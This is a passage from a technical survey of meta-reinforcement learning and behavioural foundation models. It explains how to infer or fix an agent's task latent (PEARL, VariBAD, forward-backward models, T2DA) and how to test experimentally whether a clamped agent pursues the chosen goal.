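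Least squares reduces only the reward error, and it reduces the average squared error, which large numbers of unimportant states can dominate. Tu and colleagues therefore start from the least-squares code z_LS and adjust it to keep high-reward states, G, apart from low-reward states, N. They minimise

log Σ exp(−φ(s) · z) over G + log Σ exp(φ(s) · z) over N + λ · E[(φ(s) · z − φ(s) · z_LS)²]

The first term raises the lowest predicted rewards in G, and the second lowers the highest ones in N. The third keeps the predictions near the least-squares fit. A small λ worked best when few states were rewarding, and a large λ worked best when most states gave some reward. The adjustment takes about a second.

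A forward-backward agent's success rate at steering a simulated ant through a medium-sized maze rose from 77.5% to 88.8%. In one of the large mazes it fell from 51.5% to 45.7%, but some of that fall may be chance, since there were three training runs with a spread of three to five points. Across nine navigation and manipulation environments, average success rose from 40.8% to 44.8%.

With another kind of learned features in the medium maze, the least-squares code succeeded in 74.3% of attempts with 50 dimensions but only 9.2% with 500. The adjusted code stayed at about 80% or above. More dimensions let z represent more rewards but don't guarantee that least squares will find a good z.

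The second concerns goals that consist of a single state. When a simulated humanoid had to adopt one of 50 poses, the least-squares code succeeded 14.4% of the time, compared with 50.0% for the simpler z = B(g). Adjusting B(g) raised the success rate only to 51.6%. An experimenter who can name the exact target state is probably better off computing the code directly from that state than converting it to a reward function first.

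### Trying codes out in the environment

In *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2025) start from the same least-squares code and improve it by letting the agent act. Their two methods search only for a better z and leave the policy's weights unchanged.

ReLA, the first, corrects the value estimate. The successor features give the return under the fitted reward, and a small additional network learns the return from the part of the reward that the features cannot express. The algorithm then moves z in the direction that raises the corrected estimate.

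LoLA adjusts the code without the additional network. It samples several codes near the current one, runs the policy with each from the same state for a fixed number of steps, and moves towards the codes that produced more reward. This requires a simulator that can be reset to any state the agent has visited, so it can't be used on most physical robots.

Sikchi and colleagues tested the methods on four behavioural foundation models and 64 tasks. Returns rose by 10 to 40% within a few tens of episodes. After 20 episodes, LoLA had raised them by about 10% with the simpler simulated bodies and about 40% with a humanoid. ReLA's returns dropped at first on some tasks. Because the weights never changed, the models must already have contained the better policies, which the least-squares formula had not selected.

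Further experiments pointed to two causes. Searching with the true reward led to better policies than searching with the fitted one, so the fit loses information that matters. For two of the models, a long search with the fitted reward also raised returns by 10 to 15%, so the policy for a given z was not quite optimal even for the reward that z specifies. The bound of Tu and colleagues assumes that this policy is optimal.

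These gains may not carry over to goals that the agent seldom reaches, because a few mostly failed attempts give it little information about which direction to move z. Tu and colleagues gave both methods 20 episodes per task in their nine environments, where only success earned the full reward. Averaged over five kinds of features, the success rate was 28.7% for plain least squares, 27.7% for LoLA and 20.8% for ReLA. Tu and colleagues' own adjustment, which needs no episodes, reached 35.1%.

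As with MIER, steering would require either scores based on the chosen goal or a preference search like ANOLE's. The resulting code would also be harder to interpret. Sikchi and colleagues found that quite different codes could give similar returns, and a code found this way is good because its policy does well, even if φ(s) · z doesn't resemble the chosen reward. Inferring the goal from z could therefore be misleading.

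Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, give some idea of how many behaviours a single frozen model contains. They searched its 50-dimensional code space for successful behaviours that differed from one another. They found large collections in maze navigation and object manipulation with sparse rewards, while methods that searched over policy weights found almost nothing.

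Like many users of these models, they rescale every z to the same length, √50 in their case. Doubling a reward function does not change which policy is best for it, so the length of z need not carry information about the goal. An experimenter who computes a code by hand should rescale it to the length used in training before clamping it, because the policy was trained only on codes of that length.

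### Encoding scored states with a network

A weighted sum is not the only way to represent a reward function. Frans, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, train an encoder to do it. The encoder receives 32 states, each with the reward that the chosen goal would give there, and outputs a Gaussian over codes. Like PEARL's encoder, it ignores the order of its inputs. A decoder then takes a code z drawn from this Gaussian, along with a different state, and predicts that state's reward. The two networks train together to maximise

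Σ log q(r(s) | s, z) − β · KL(p(z | scored states) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term favors accurate predictions, and the second is a penalty like PEARL's. Since the decoder has to predict rewards for states that the encoder did not receive, the code must describe the whole reward function, not just the 32 scores. The code cannot directly describe the dynamics, because the encoder never receives actions or next states.

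The training rewards are random functions. A third of them give −1 per step until the agent reaches a particular state, a third are random linear functions of the state, and a third are small neural networks with random weights. A function that gave every state an unrelated reward would be useless for training, because no code much shorter than the full list of rewards could describe it.

After training the encoder, Frans and colleagues freeze it and train a policy to maximise each random reward function, given its code. If the encoder kept changing, the same reward function would have a different code from one training step to the next.

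To specify a goal, the experimenter scores some states and runs the encoder once. In the gridworld, the sample could include all 25 cells. In a larger environment, a random sample could easily miss the goal. If 1% of states are rewarding, 32 states drawn at random contain none of them about 72% of the time, so the experimenter would need to include some goal states deliberately. As with VariBAD, the experimenter can run the decoder to check what reward the code stands for.

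Frans and colleagues compared their agent with forward-backward and successor-feature agents, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Test | Functional reward encoding | Forward-backward | Successor features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze, reaching a location | 48.8 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Ant in a maze, all tasks | 52.8 | 25.8 | 11.8 |
| Walker, target velocity | 34 | 64 | 38 |
| Cheetah, target velocity | 20 | 51 | 25 |
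| Robot arm in a kitchen | 66 | 3 | 1 |
| Average over the three benchmarks | 57 | 24 | 18 |

Their agent did best overall and used only 32 scored states, compared with 5,120 for the other two. But it did worse on the velocity tasks, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the code, because the new agent used a different learning algorithm and forward-backward results vary a lot with the implementation. On the same large ant maze, Tu and colleagues report 52.4% success for the forward-backward design, while Zheng and colleagues report about 25%.

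Training on all three kinds of random reward gave a higher total score than training on any one or two of them. But the choice of random rewards limits what a person can ask for, and Frans and colleagues describe their choice as somewhat ad hoc. If designers know that goals will depend only on position, for example, they can add more random rewards based on position.

### From a sentence to a code

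Some goals are easier to describe in words than to express as scores for states. *Text-to-Decision Agent* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent, T2DA, whose code comes from a written instruction. T2DA is closer to PEARL than the behavioural foundation models are, because it learns from a family of separate tasks, each with its own rewards, stored trajectories and short description. Training has three stages.

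First, an encoder turns a whole trajectory into a task embedding of 256 numbers. A decoder then uses the embedding to predict rewards and next states in a different trajectory from the same task. If the decoder predicted the same trajectory, the encoder could copy details of that trajectory into the embedding.

The second stage connects these embeddings with language. Zhang and colleagues freeze the trajectory encoder and use a pretrained language model as the text encoder. They train the text encoder on batches of trajectories paired with descriptions, so that each description's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own trajectory's embedding and away from those of the other trajectories in the batch. CLIP uses the same method to match images with captions. The embedding of "run at speed 2" should therefore end up close to that of a trajectory in which the reward favoured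 running at speed 2.

In the third stage, a policy learns to reproduce the stored behaviour from the state and the text embedding. The policy is either a transformer that predicts the next action or a diffusion model that refines random noise step by step into a plan of states and actions. In a new task, the agent encodes the instruction once and uses that embedding for the whole episode.

Three of the four test environments had 45 training tasks and five test tasks. A point robot had to reach a location, a cheetah had to run at a target speed, and an ant had to walk in a target direction. The instructions followed a fixed pattern, such as "Please run at the target velocity of" followed by a number. The fourth environment was Meta-World, with 18 training tasks such as opening a drawer or locking a door. (The paper's text mentions four Meta-World test tasks, but its table lists six.) These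 are the average returns on the test tasks, after training on data of mixed quality:

| Environment | T2DA, transformer | T2DA, diffusion | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | −7.2 | −8.4 | −11.4 |
| Cheetah, target speed | −70.3 | −60.4 | −92.6 |
| Ant, target direction | 970.3 | 570.6 | 786.9 |
| Meta-World | 1,274.5 | 1,376.4 | 1,187.6 |

In the first two rows, the best other method was an offline meta-reinforcement-learning agent that had to infer the task from its own experience, so T2DA had the advantage of being told the goal. In the last two rows, the best other method was BAKU, an imitation method that also reads the instruction. BAKU and another imitation method that reads the instruction both beat the diffusion version of T2DA on the ant tasks.

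The cheetah result is good evidence that the instruction controls the goal. A return of −60.4 over 200 steps means the cheetah's speed differed from the target by at most about 0.3 on average, including while it accelerated, and the targets ranged from 0.075 to 3.

The point-robot result is much weaker. At each of 20 steps, the robot's reward is the negative of its distance to the goal. If the goals were spread over the square the paper describes, a robot that never left the centre would average a total of about −7.7, hardly worse than T2DA's −7.2. Three of the other methods scored below −14.1, which is worse than a robot would score by staying at the centre with the goal in a corner, so the goals may have been further away than the paper states.

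Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the design one at a time. For the transformer version on the ant tasks, the return was 963.4 with the full design, 891.0 without the first stage, 792.3 with a language model not aligned with the trajectories, and 242.6 with no text. About three quarters of the benefit of text therefore came from just having an input that distinguished the tasks, and the rest came from the alignment.

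In the aligned space, the embeddings of target speeds lay along a line and those of directions formed a ring, which helps explain how the agent could handle numbers it had not trained on. The test instructions for these tasks used the same wording as the training instructions, so the results give little evidence of how the agent would respond to a goal in someone's own words.

The transformer version also takes as input, at each step, the return it still has to collect. This number starts at a target value and falls by each reward the agent receives. If the instruction named one goal and the environment rewarded another, the number would still depend on the environment's rewards, even with the text embedding clamped. To prevent this, an experimenter would have to calculate it from the chosen goal's rewards instead.

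## Fixing the latent while the agent runs

An experimenter who has a code for the chosen goal can hold the latent at that value with only a small change to the program that runs the agent. The change depends on where the policy gets its information about the task, and some policies get it from several places.

### PEARL: stop drawing new codes

A clamped PEARL skips the usual updating of its belief between episodes and keeps acting on one code:

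```
z = chosen code
for each episode:
    s = starting state
    until the episode ends:
        a = policy(s, z)
        s = next state
```

This loop does not use the encoder. Researchers have tested the procedure only in environments that rewarded the goal the code represents. Wu and colleagues ran their modified PEARL this way with joined codes, and ANOLE acts on a fixed code after its queries end.

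The mean of a belief is usually a better code than a random draw from it. If the belief has a standard deviation of 0.4 in each of five dimensions, a draw is typically about 0.9 from the mean, and that variation doesn't help a clamped agent.

The clamp can last for one episode or be permanent. If new transitions still go into the context, the agent can return to its real task once the clamp is removed, though it may have learned little about that task while clamped. In the gridworld, an agent clamped to the bottom right corner walks four cells to the right and stays there. It rules out the same three candidate cells in every episode, so a longer clamp doesn't narrow the candidates further.

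### VariBAD: overwrite the belief at every step

VariBAD's encoder produces a new belief after every observation, so the experimenter has to step in each time:

```
h = encoder's initial memory
at every step:
    h, mean, variance = encoder(h, last action, last reward, s)
    mean, variance = saved mean, saved variance
    a = policy(s, mean, variance)
```

The encoder computes each belief from its memory h, not from the numbers it sent to the policy one step earlier, so a value that the experimenter writes only once affects one action and then disappears. For the same reason, the agent's real belief remains in h during the clamp and returns as soon as the overwriting stops. This procedure is inferred from the architecture. Zintgraf and colleagues let the encoder supply the belief throughout their experiments.

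Fixing the latent requires overwriting the variance as well as the mean. If only the mean is overwritten at the start of a new task, the policy receives the chosen goal's mean with the wide variance of an agent that has no experience yet. It may never have encountered that combination in training, and it might search instead of going to the goal. The new variance must also be in the format the policy reads. If the policy reads the logarithm of the variance, entering zero to indicate certainty instead sets the variance to 1, which is the uncertainty of the prior. Copying all the numbers from a belief that settled on the chosen goal avoids both mistakes.

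A clamped agent acts as if certain of its task from the first step, and whether the policy has practised this depends on the length of the training trials. In the gridworld, a trial lasts four episodes, and the agent keeps its belief when it returns to the start. An agent that searches systematically finds the goal in the first episode in two thirds of trials (14 of 21 cells) and by the end of the second in all of them. It therefore knows the goal at the start of (0 + 2/3 + 1 + 1)/4, or two thirds, of episodes, so the policy has had plenty of practice at leaving the starting cell with a tight belief.

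If each trial had lasted only one episode, the policy would not have had this practice. The belief would have become tight only when the agent reached the goal, where the right action is to stay. A policy trained that way might respond to a clamp by standing still at the start.

For the locomotion tasks, Zintgraf and colleagues trained on two episodes per trial and added a flag to the state to mark the reset between them. It is probably safest to start a clamped run as if it were a second episode, with the flag set.

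### Belief networks: overwrite the layer that the policy reads

The policy of Humplik and colleagues reads the belief network's last hidden layer, not its prediction, so overwriting the prediction with "bottom right" would change nothing in the agent's behaviour. The experimenter has to overwrite the hidden layer instead:

```
f_saved = hidden layer from a run that found the chosen goal
at every step:
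    f = hidden layer of the belief network
    f = f_saved
    a, memory = policy(s, last action, last reward, f, memory)
```

This procedure is also inferred from the architecture. It copies the hidden vector from a real run instead of constructing one because many vectors can produce the same prediction, and because Kuo and colleagues found that exact beliefs translate poorly into the states of recurrent layers.

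An experimenter could set the goal more simply in Humplik and colleagues' Numpad agent by putting the chosen tile sequence in the agent's cue. In training, the cue showed the whole sequence in one episode out of five. It was always correct, so the policy could benefit from using it, but it's uncertain what the agent would do if the tiles contradicted the cue.

### Other routes from the real task to the action

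This clamp may fail because the policy receives the last reward as well as the overwritten layer, as the last line of the belief network's pseudocode shows. The policy also usually has its own memory. If the clamp points to the bottom right corner and the agent collects only penalties there, its memory can record the penalties and the policy can learn to look elsewhere.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* (2021) argues that the memory of an RL² agent already estimates the hidden task. This would explain an earlier finding that adding a belief network's output to the agent's inputs left its final behaviour qualitatively the same. If the memory alone can support that behaviour, the policy may not need the clamped input. When the two disagree, whether the policy follows the memory or the clamped input probably depends on the details of training.

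Humplik and colleagues also built policies without memory, but these worked only in tasks where the belief network became useful early in training. These policies still received the last action and reward as inputs, so a little information about the real task could reach them even with the latent fixed.

To find every such route, the experimenter can list the policy's inputs and trace each one back to the environment. These are the routes in the agents and environments discussed so far:

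| Route | Where it occurs | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder updates the latent | VariBAD, belief networks | Overwrite the latent at every step |
| The policy reads the last reward | Agents of Humplik and colleagues | Replace the reward with the one the chosen goal would give |
| The policy remembers earlier rewards | The same agents, when they have a memory | Replace the rewards from the first step onwards |
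| The policy reads the return still to be collected | T2DA's transformer version | Calculate it from the chosen goal's rewards |
| The state reveals the real goal | Numpad, where tiles light up in the right order; the semicircle task, where reaching the target sends the agent back to the centre | Change the environment |
| The episode ends at the real goal | The Wind task of Grigsby and colleagues | Let the episode continue |
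| A separate procedure re-estimates the task vector | MetaBFM | Switch the procedure off |

A simple test can detect whether rewards still influence the clamped agent. The experimenter records a run and feeds the same states and actions through the agent twice, once with the recorded rewards and once with different ones. If the action probabilities differ at any step, reward information is still reaching the policy. The recording should cover a whole trial, because a remembered reward may not affect behaviour until many steps later. The test cannot detect the influence of the tile lights or the early end of an episode, since those reach the agent without any reward signal.

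In MetaBFM, Grigsby and colleagues multiply the policy's internal response to reward by a number β, which they vary during training. Setting β to 0 stops rewards from affecting the policy through its reward input. Because the policy has trained in this condition, the missing signal does not disrupt its behavior.

In the published tests of MetaBFM, the agent kept re-estimating z from the rewards it received, so an experimenter would have to stop the re-estimation and supply a fixed z. The part that estimates the dynamics also takes the agent's history as input. Grigsby and colleagues define that history to include rewards, so it would be worth checking whether the implementation passes rewards to that part.

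### Overwriting the latent or supplying false evidence

An experimenter could also leave the latent alone and give the encoder false evidence for the chosen goal. This is much less reliable if the real evidence stays in the context. Suppose that PEARL has 20 real transitions whose factors point to a code of −1, and the experimenter adds 60 fabricated ones that point to +1. If all the factors have the same variance, the mean of the belief is

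(60 · 1 + 20 · (−1)) / 80 = 0.5

Although three quarters of the evidence is fabricated, the code is only halfway between zero and the chosen value. A mean of 0.9 would require 380 fabricated transitions in total, or 19 for each real one. The agent also keeps collecting real evidence. Episodes in the benchmarks of Rakelly and colleagues last 200 steps, so one more episode of transitions pointing to −1 would lower the mean from 0.5 to about −0.57.

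The belief's variance does not reflect the conflict between the real and fabricated evidence. If each factor has a variance of 0.5, the belief based on 80 transitions has a standard deviation of about 0.08. The agent would then act with great confidence on a code near 0.5, which might stand for a third task that neither set of evidence supports.

An exact Bayesian belief would react quite differently to fabricated rewards. If the gridworld agent has already stepped on the bottom right corner and received −0.1, the probability of a goal there is zero, and no number of fabricated rewards can raise it, because each update multiplies the previous probability. A single fabricated +1 in that corner would also reduce every other probability to zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. A learned encoder would still output some belief, but no training task could have produced the evidence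 it received.

The experimenter can avoid the contradiction by replacing the real rewards instead of adding to them. Each time the agent acts, a program calculates the reward that the chosen goal would give and passes it to the agent. The encoder, the policy's memory and any direct reward input then receive consistent evidence. The agent still explores normally and can keep learning about the dynamics.

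Replacing the rewards works well for redirecting an agent but reveals little about the latent. An RL² agent with no explicit latent should respond the same way, because the rewards it receives are those of a different task. Overwriting the latent is a more specific test, since it changes one variable and leaves the evidence unchanged. If task information also reaches the policy by other routes, the experimenter can combine the two methods, overwriting the latent and replacing the rewards so that the other routes don't contradict it.

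False rewards are also a known security problem. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) studies agents that predict the best action from a record of past transitions. Attackers alter the rewards in that record to influence later actions. The paper proposes defending against this with an extra stage of training on altered rewards, during which the attacker also adapts. An agent trained this way would probably also resist an experimenter's false evidence. If the resistance lay in an encoder, overwriting the latent would bypass it, because the overwriting happens after the encoder runs.

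### Holding only the goal part

When tasks differ in their dynamics as well as their rewards, fixing the whole latent also fixes the agent's assumptions about the dynamics. A robot clamped to "walk left on dry ground" would keep its dry-ground gait on ice. An agent with separate codes for goal and physics allows a partial clamp:

```
g = chosen goal code
for each episode:
    p = physics code inferred from the context
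    run the episode with policy(s, g, p)
    add the new transitions to the context
```

Wu and colleagues tested part of this procedure in their real-robot experiment, but they did not keep updating the physics code while holding the goal code fixed. Updating it in an environment that rewards a different goal carries a risk, because their physics encoder also takes rewards as input. Training discourages the physics code from depending on the goal but does not guarantee that it won't.

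A safer design gives the dynamics encoder no rewards. The encoder can do without them, as in the Wind task of Grigsby and colleagues, where a point moves by its chosen action plus a constant, hidden wind. If the point starts at (0, 0), tries to move by (0.1, 0) and ends up at (0.05, 0.03), the wind must be (−0.05, 0.03). One transition is therefore enough to determine the dynamics, whatever the goal is.

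In *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) built a behavioural foundation model on this principle. A transformer takes an unordered set of states, actions and next states and produces a vector h that describes the dynamics. The experimenter computes the task vector z from a reward function as usual, and the policy uses both vectors. Neither h nor z depends on the reward the agent receives from the environment, so the goal stays fixed while the agent adapts to new dynamics.

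They compared two versions of this design with an ordinary forward-backward model, which has no information about the dynamics beyond the current state. They also included a model that receives a label for each training environment. In one family of tasks, an ant had to walk forwards in wind from different directions. In the other, a point had to reach a goal in mazes with different layouts. Higher scores are better:

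| Model | Ant, training winds | Ant, new winds | Maze, training layouts | Maze, new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forward-backward | 390 | 250 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Environment label | 780 | 50 | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Belief-FB | 680 | 550 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 740 | 640 | 0.88 | 0.55 |

The ordinary model did badly even in environments it had trained on. Bobrin and colleagues attribute this to the model averaging over the different dynamics, which produces a compromise that suits none of them. The labels worked very well in familiar environments but failed in new ones, which have no label from training. An experimenter who clamps the whole latent, including the dynamics, takes a similar risk.

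Rotation-FB scored highest in new environments, but its task vector z may be harder to clamp. During training, it draws z from a region around the current dynamics vector h, so that the policies for different environments interfere less with one another. This makes z depend on h, so if an experimenter holds z fixed while h changes greatly, the policy could receive a pair unlike any in its training. Belief-FB draws z independently of h and so should tolerate such changes better.

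VariBAD does not allow a partial clamp of this kind, because its training does not assign the goal and the dynamics to separate dimensions. The experimenter could look for dimensions that change only with the goal, but there may not be any.

### What a clamp does to exploration

Fixing the latent removes the agent's uncertainty about its goal, and so its reason to search. This helps when only the reward varies, but hurts when the agent still has to learn the dynamics. With one fixed latent, PEARL repeats much the same behaviour in every episode. In VariBAD, a tight belief represents having nothing left to learn about the task, including friction or the weight of a limb. An agent with such a belief will collect evidence about the dynamics only by accident, and it cannot use that evidence if the experimenter has fixed the whole latent.

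One remedy is to explore first and then fix the latent. Bobrin and colleagues let a random policy collect a single trajectory in each new environment and computed h from it. In their maze tasks, performance was poor when the encoder received fewer than 100 steps, the length of a full episode, and levelled off beyond that. They acknowledge that random actions may reveal too little in more complex environments.

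MetaBFM can explore more deliberately while keeping its task vector z, because a parameter α balances exploration against the goal that z describes. At α = 0, the policy pursues that goal. At α = 1, with β = 0, it seeks out states that are new in the current trial and transitions that its dynamics model predicts badly. An experimenter could hold z fixed throughout, run the first episodes with a high α so that the agent learns the dynamics, and then set α to 0.

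Grigsby and colleagues tested such a schedule in a gridworld with sparse rewards and hidden layouts. Agents that explored first did better later on than agents that pursued z from the start. However, these agents also used exploration to find rewards and improve z, which a clamped agent would not do, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from learning the layout.

They tested the value of dynamics information more directly with a simulated humanoid that had to copy recorded movements in varying wind and gravity. An agent trained across these conditions without an estimate of the dynamics had an average position error of 132.7. Adding the estimate lowered the error to 121.5, compared with 117.2 for an agent trained without the disturbances. The estimate thus closed about 70% of the gap between training with and without disturbances. An experimenter who fixed the dynamics estimate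 along with the goal would lose this benefit.

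## Testing whether the clamped agent pursues the chosen goal

If the environment rewards the same goal that the clamp specifies, a high return doesn't show which of the two the agent followed. To tell them apart, the experimenter can clamp the agent to goal A, have the environment reward goal B, and score the agent's recorded path under both reward functions. An agent that pursues A should score badly under B's reward function and well under A's, even though it never receives A's rewards.

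### One path, two scores

In the gridworld, let A be the top right corner, eight moves from the start, and B the top left corner, four moves from the start. A step that ends on the goal earns +1 instead of −0.1, a gain of 1.1, so a 15-step episode scores

score = −1.5 + 1.1 · (number of steps that end on the goal)

From the usual start, at most eight steps can end on A and at most 12 on B, so the highest possible scores are 7.3 for A and 11.7 for B. Because these maxima differ, converting each score into a share, the number of steps on the goal divided by the maximum possible, makes the goals comparable. The share for A minus the share for B is then 1 for an agent that pursues only A and −1 for one that pursues only B.

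| What the agent does | Score under A | Score under B | Share for A minus share for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to A without crossing B, and stays | 7.3 | −1.5 | 1.00 |
| Goes to A by way of B, and stays | 7.3 | −0.4 | 0.92 |
| Goes to A, leaves at once, and walks along the top row to B | −0.4 | 2.9 | −0.21 |
| Already knows B, goes straight there, and stays | −1.5 | 11.7 | −1.00 |
| Never leaves the start | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.00 |

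The last row shows why the test needs both scores. An agent that the clamp has merely disabled scores as badly under B as one that follows the clamp perfectly, so only the score under A distinguishes them.

An agent that reaches A by way of B gives the best evidence, although its number is slightly lower. It receives +1 at B, then keeps walking and takes penalties for 11 steps. Only one of the 70 shortest routes to A crosses B, so an experimenter who wants to see this behavior should start the agent on B, where staying put would earn it +1 at every step.

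If the agent tries A and then leaves, it probably remembers the penalty, which is one way information can bypass the clamp. To catch such leaks, the test should run for a whole trial of four episodes. The experimenter should also reverse the roles, clamping to B while the environment rewards A, in case the agent tends to go to the top right corner regardless of its latent. The 21 possible goals give 420 ordered pairs to try, which is not many for so small an environment.

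If the policy has no memory and every route around the clamp is closed, the conflict mainly confirms that the clamp is complete. The rerouting tests below address the harder question of whether such an agent's behaviour counts as pursuing A.

Goal A should come from the training tasks, at least at first, because if a clamp failed on an unfamiliar goal, it would be hard to know whether the clamp or the agent was the cause. Hoppmann and Scholz cite a comparison on unfamiliar locomotion tasks in which VariBAD's returns ranged from about −100 to −300, while a transformer-based agent's returns stayed near −100.

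### Controls

Running the agent with random codes measures how often it reaches A by chance. If each random code behaved like the code for one of the 21 goals, the average score under A would be (7.3 − 20 · 1.5)/21, or about −1.1. If random codes score much higher, the agent probably goes to A whenever its latent is unusual.

The code for another task, such as reaching the bottom right corner, is a stricter control because the policy was trained with it. It should send the agent to the bottom right, scoring 11.7 under that goal and −1.5 under both A and B. To pass this control, the agent must score well under the bottom right goal as well as poorly under A.

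In *Disentangled Multi-Context Meta-Learning*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a four-legged robot's walking policy to read one code for the terrain and another for the robot's physical properties. On steep upward stairs, the policy succeeded in 1,892 of 2,000 trials. When given the terrain code for walking down stairs and random codes for the robot, it succeeded in 1,323, fewer than the 1,580 for a policy trained without codes. The policy must therefore have been using the codes.

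With the wrong codes, the robot fell more often but did not pursue a different goal. It receives its target velocity as a separate input and kept following that command. Its speed error rose only from 0.082 to 0.093 m/s. A lower score under a wrong code therefore shows only that the code matters, which is the weakest of the three claims about a clamp.

Running the agent with normal inference and no clamp shows whether the environment's reward could have led it to B. In the gridworld, VariBAD should score about 11.7 under B from the third episode on. If the unclamped agent never finds B, we can't learn anything about the clamp from the clamped agent's failure to go there.

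A policy given the true task serves as the performance ceiling. One can work out this ceiling by hand in the gridworld, but a running robot requires training such a policy, preferably with the same learning algorithm as the agent being tested. Zintgraf and colleagues trained one and found that PEARL slightly outperformed it, probably because PEARL uses a different algorithm.

*What is Going on Inside Recurrent Meta Reinforcement Learning Agents?* describes a useful variant. Alver and Precup trained an agent in a corridor with a goal at one end or the other. They erased its memory between the two episodes of a trial and told it which task it was in from the second episode on. It did as well as an ordinary RL² agent, which searches in the first episode and goes straight to the goal in the second. So the ordinary agent only needed to carry over the identity of the task. The label was always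 true, so this was not a conflict test, but it would have been if they had told the agent "left" when the goal was on the right.

Another control is a policy that receives no task information. *Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Feature Embedding Spaces* (2021) reports results for an agent without its task embedding on Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark. The full agent improved faster, but the agent without the embedding was still competitive on some benchmarks. On tasks like these, a high return is poor evidence that the agent uses its code. A conflict test is harder to pass without using the code if A and B require different behaviour, because a policy with no task information cannot go to A under one clamp and to B under the other.

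### Pursuit or a practised route

An agent could pass all of this by following a route it has practised. Starting it somewhere new is the obvious check, but the top right corner is a poor goal for it. Suppose the agent has memorised "right four times, up four times, stay", and that a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The sequence then ends in the top right corner from every cell, because surplus moves have no effect. Starting from the bottom right, the agent would push against the wall four times, climb, and score its usual 7.3. An agent taking the shortest route to the corner would score 11.7, so only the score would reveal the memorised route. If the memorised sequence were "up four times, right four times", it would also score 11.7 from that start, and the score wouldn't distinguish the two agents either.

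The centre of the grid is a better goal for this test. From the usual start, an agent reaches it by moving right twice and up twice. From the top left corner, an agent that repeats those moves ends two cells above the centre and scores −1.5, while an agent pursuing the centre moves right twice and down twice and scores 11.7.

VariBAD's policy cannot memorise a sequence in this sense, because it has no memory. With the belief clamped, it is equivalent to a table that gives the probabilities of the five actions in each of the 25 cells. An experimenter can read the whole table by placing the agent in every cell. The cells away from the usual routes are the ones worth checking, because the policy was trained little there. During training, an agent with a settled belief is mostly travelling from the start to the goal or already at the goal.

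Pushing the agent off course during an episode also tests whether it pursues the chosen goal. Suppose the agent reaches A on step 8 and the experimenter moves it to the centre after step 10. If it walks back, it arrives on step 14 and scores 4.0 under A, compared with 1.8 if it does not. With a cheetah clamped to a target speed, the experimenter can shove it to slow it down, then check whether it returns to the clamped speed, the speed the environment rewards, or neither.

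Blocking the agent's usual path can be an unfair test, though it seems the most natural one. Suppose the agent usually goes along the bottom and up the right edge, and the experimenter walls off the middle cell of that edge. An agent that bumped into the wall once and then went around it would reach A on step 11 and score 4.0. A clamped VariBAD agent that always takes its most probable action would push against the wall until the episode ended, because neither its position nor its belief changes when a move fails. It would score −1.5 even if it had an excellent route to A from every other cell. Because the clamp removes the agent's only way of registering the wall, the test is fair only if the agent can observe the obstacle or if its estimate of the dynamics can still change.

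### Sweeping the code

If the code specifies a goal, changing the code gradually should change the behaviour in an orderly way. In the gridworld, the experimenter could clamp the agent to the code for each of the five cells in the top row, moving from B to A, and check that the destination shifts one cell to the right each time.

Kim and colleagues did this with payload. They put a robot with no payload on flat ground and gave it codes from robots that carried different weights:

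| Payload the code stands for | −1.5 kg | 0 kg | 3 kg | 6 kg | 9 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean body height | 0.327 m | 0.329 m | 0.341 m | 0.374 m | 0.387 m |

The robot stood taller as the code was set to heavier loads, apparently to compensate for weight it wasn't carrying. If height were unrelated to the code, the five heights would come out in increasing order about once in 120 times. The trend also continued at 6 and 9 kg, although the policy had trained with at most 4 kg. This is good evidence that the code controls posture even when it contradicts the true payload. However, the code is an estimate of the robot's body, and the robot's goal stayed the same.

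Mixtures of two codes are harder to interpret. The code halfway between those for A and B may stand for the middle of the top row, or for no task at all. A sudden switch from B to A as the mixture changes would suggest that the agent has separate routines for the two goals, but it wouldn't show that either routine fails to pursue its goal.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

The difference in shares measures which goal the agent served on one path. To measure how robustly it pursues A, one can count the starting cells from which it ends the episode on A. Each of the 24 other cells is at most eight moves from A, so an agent that fully pursues A ends there from all 24.

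Another measure is how well goal A predicts single actions. The score is the fraction of the 24 cells in which the agent's move brings it closer to A. In 16 cells, two of the five actions do so, and in the eight along the top and right edges, only one does. An agent that picks actions at random would therefore score (16 · 2/5 + 8 · 1/5)/24, which is one third.

This measure can be high even when the agent pursues the wrong goal. An agent that pursues B by going up to the top row and then left moves closer to A in 20 of the 24 cells (83%), because moving up brings it closer to both goals, but it never ends on A. Counting where the agent ends up avoids this problem. So does choosing goals that share no moves, such as the top left and bottom right corners, which an agent at the usual start reaches by going only up and only right, respectively.

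Neither count is practical for a robot with continuous movements, because its starting states can't all be listed. The experimenter has to sample them instead, and the result depends on whether the sample includes the difficult ones.

### Why a decoded goal proves little

If an experimenter clamps VariBAD's latent to the code for goal A, the decoder will probably predict reward at A and nowhere else. This confirms that the chosen code was the intended one, but it is almost no evidence about whether the agent pursues A. The decoder computes its prediction from the code, and the policy doesn't use that prediction, so the decoder would still predict reward at A even if the policy ignored the latent entirely.

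Most evidence about what task beliefs represent is weak because it shows only that the latent varies with the task, as many other things inside an agent do. *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning* plots five-dimensional beliefs in which similar tasks tend to have large values in the same dimensions. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the beliefs for 20 random tasks in each environment and reports how closely they align. The Numpad read-outs of Humplik and colleagues have the same limitation. Such evidence is still useful for choosing a code or spotting an encoder that has failed.

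### Swapping latents between runs

In ordinary runs, an agent that has found A differs from one that has found B in its belief, history and position, so its later trips to A could depend on any of these. A swap changes only the belief and leaves the history and position the same.

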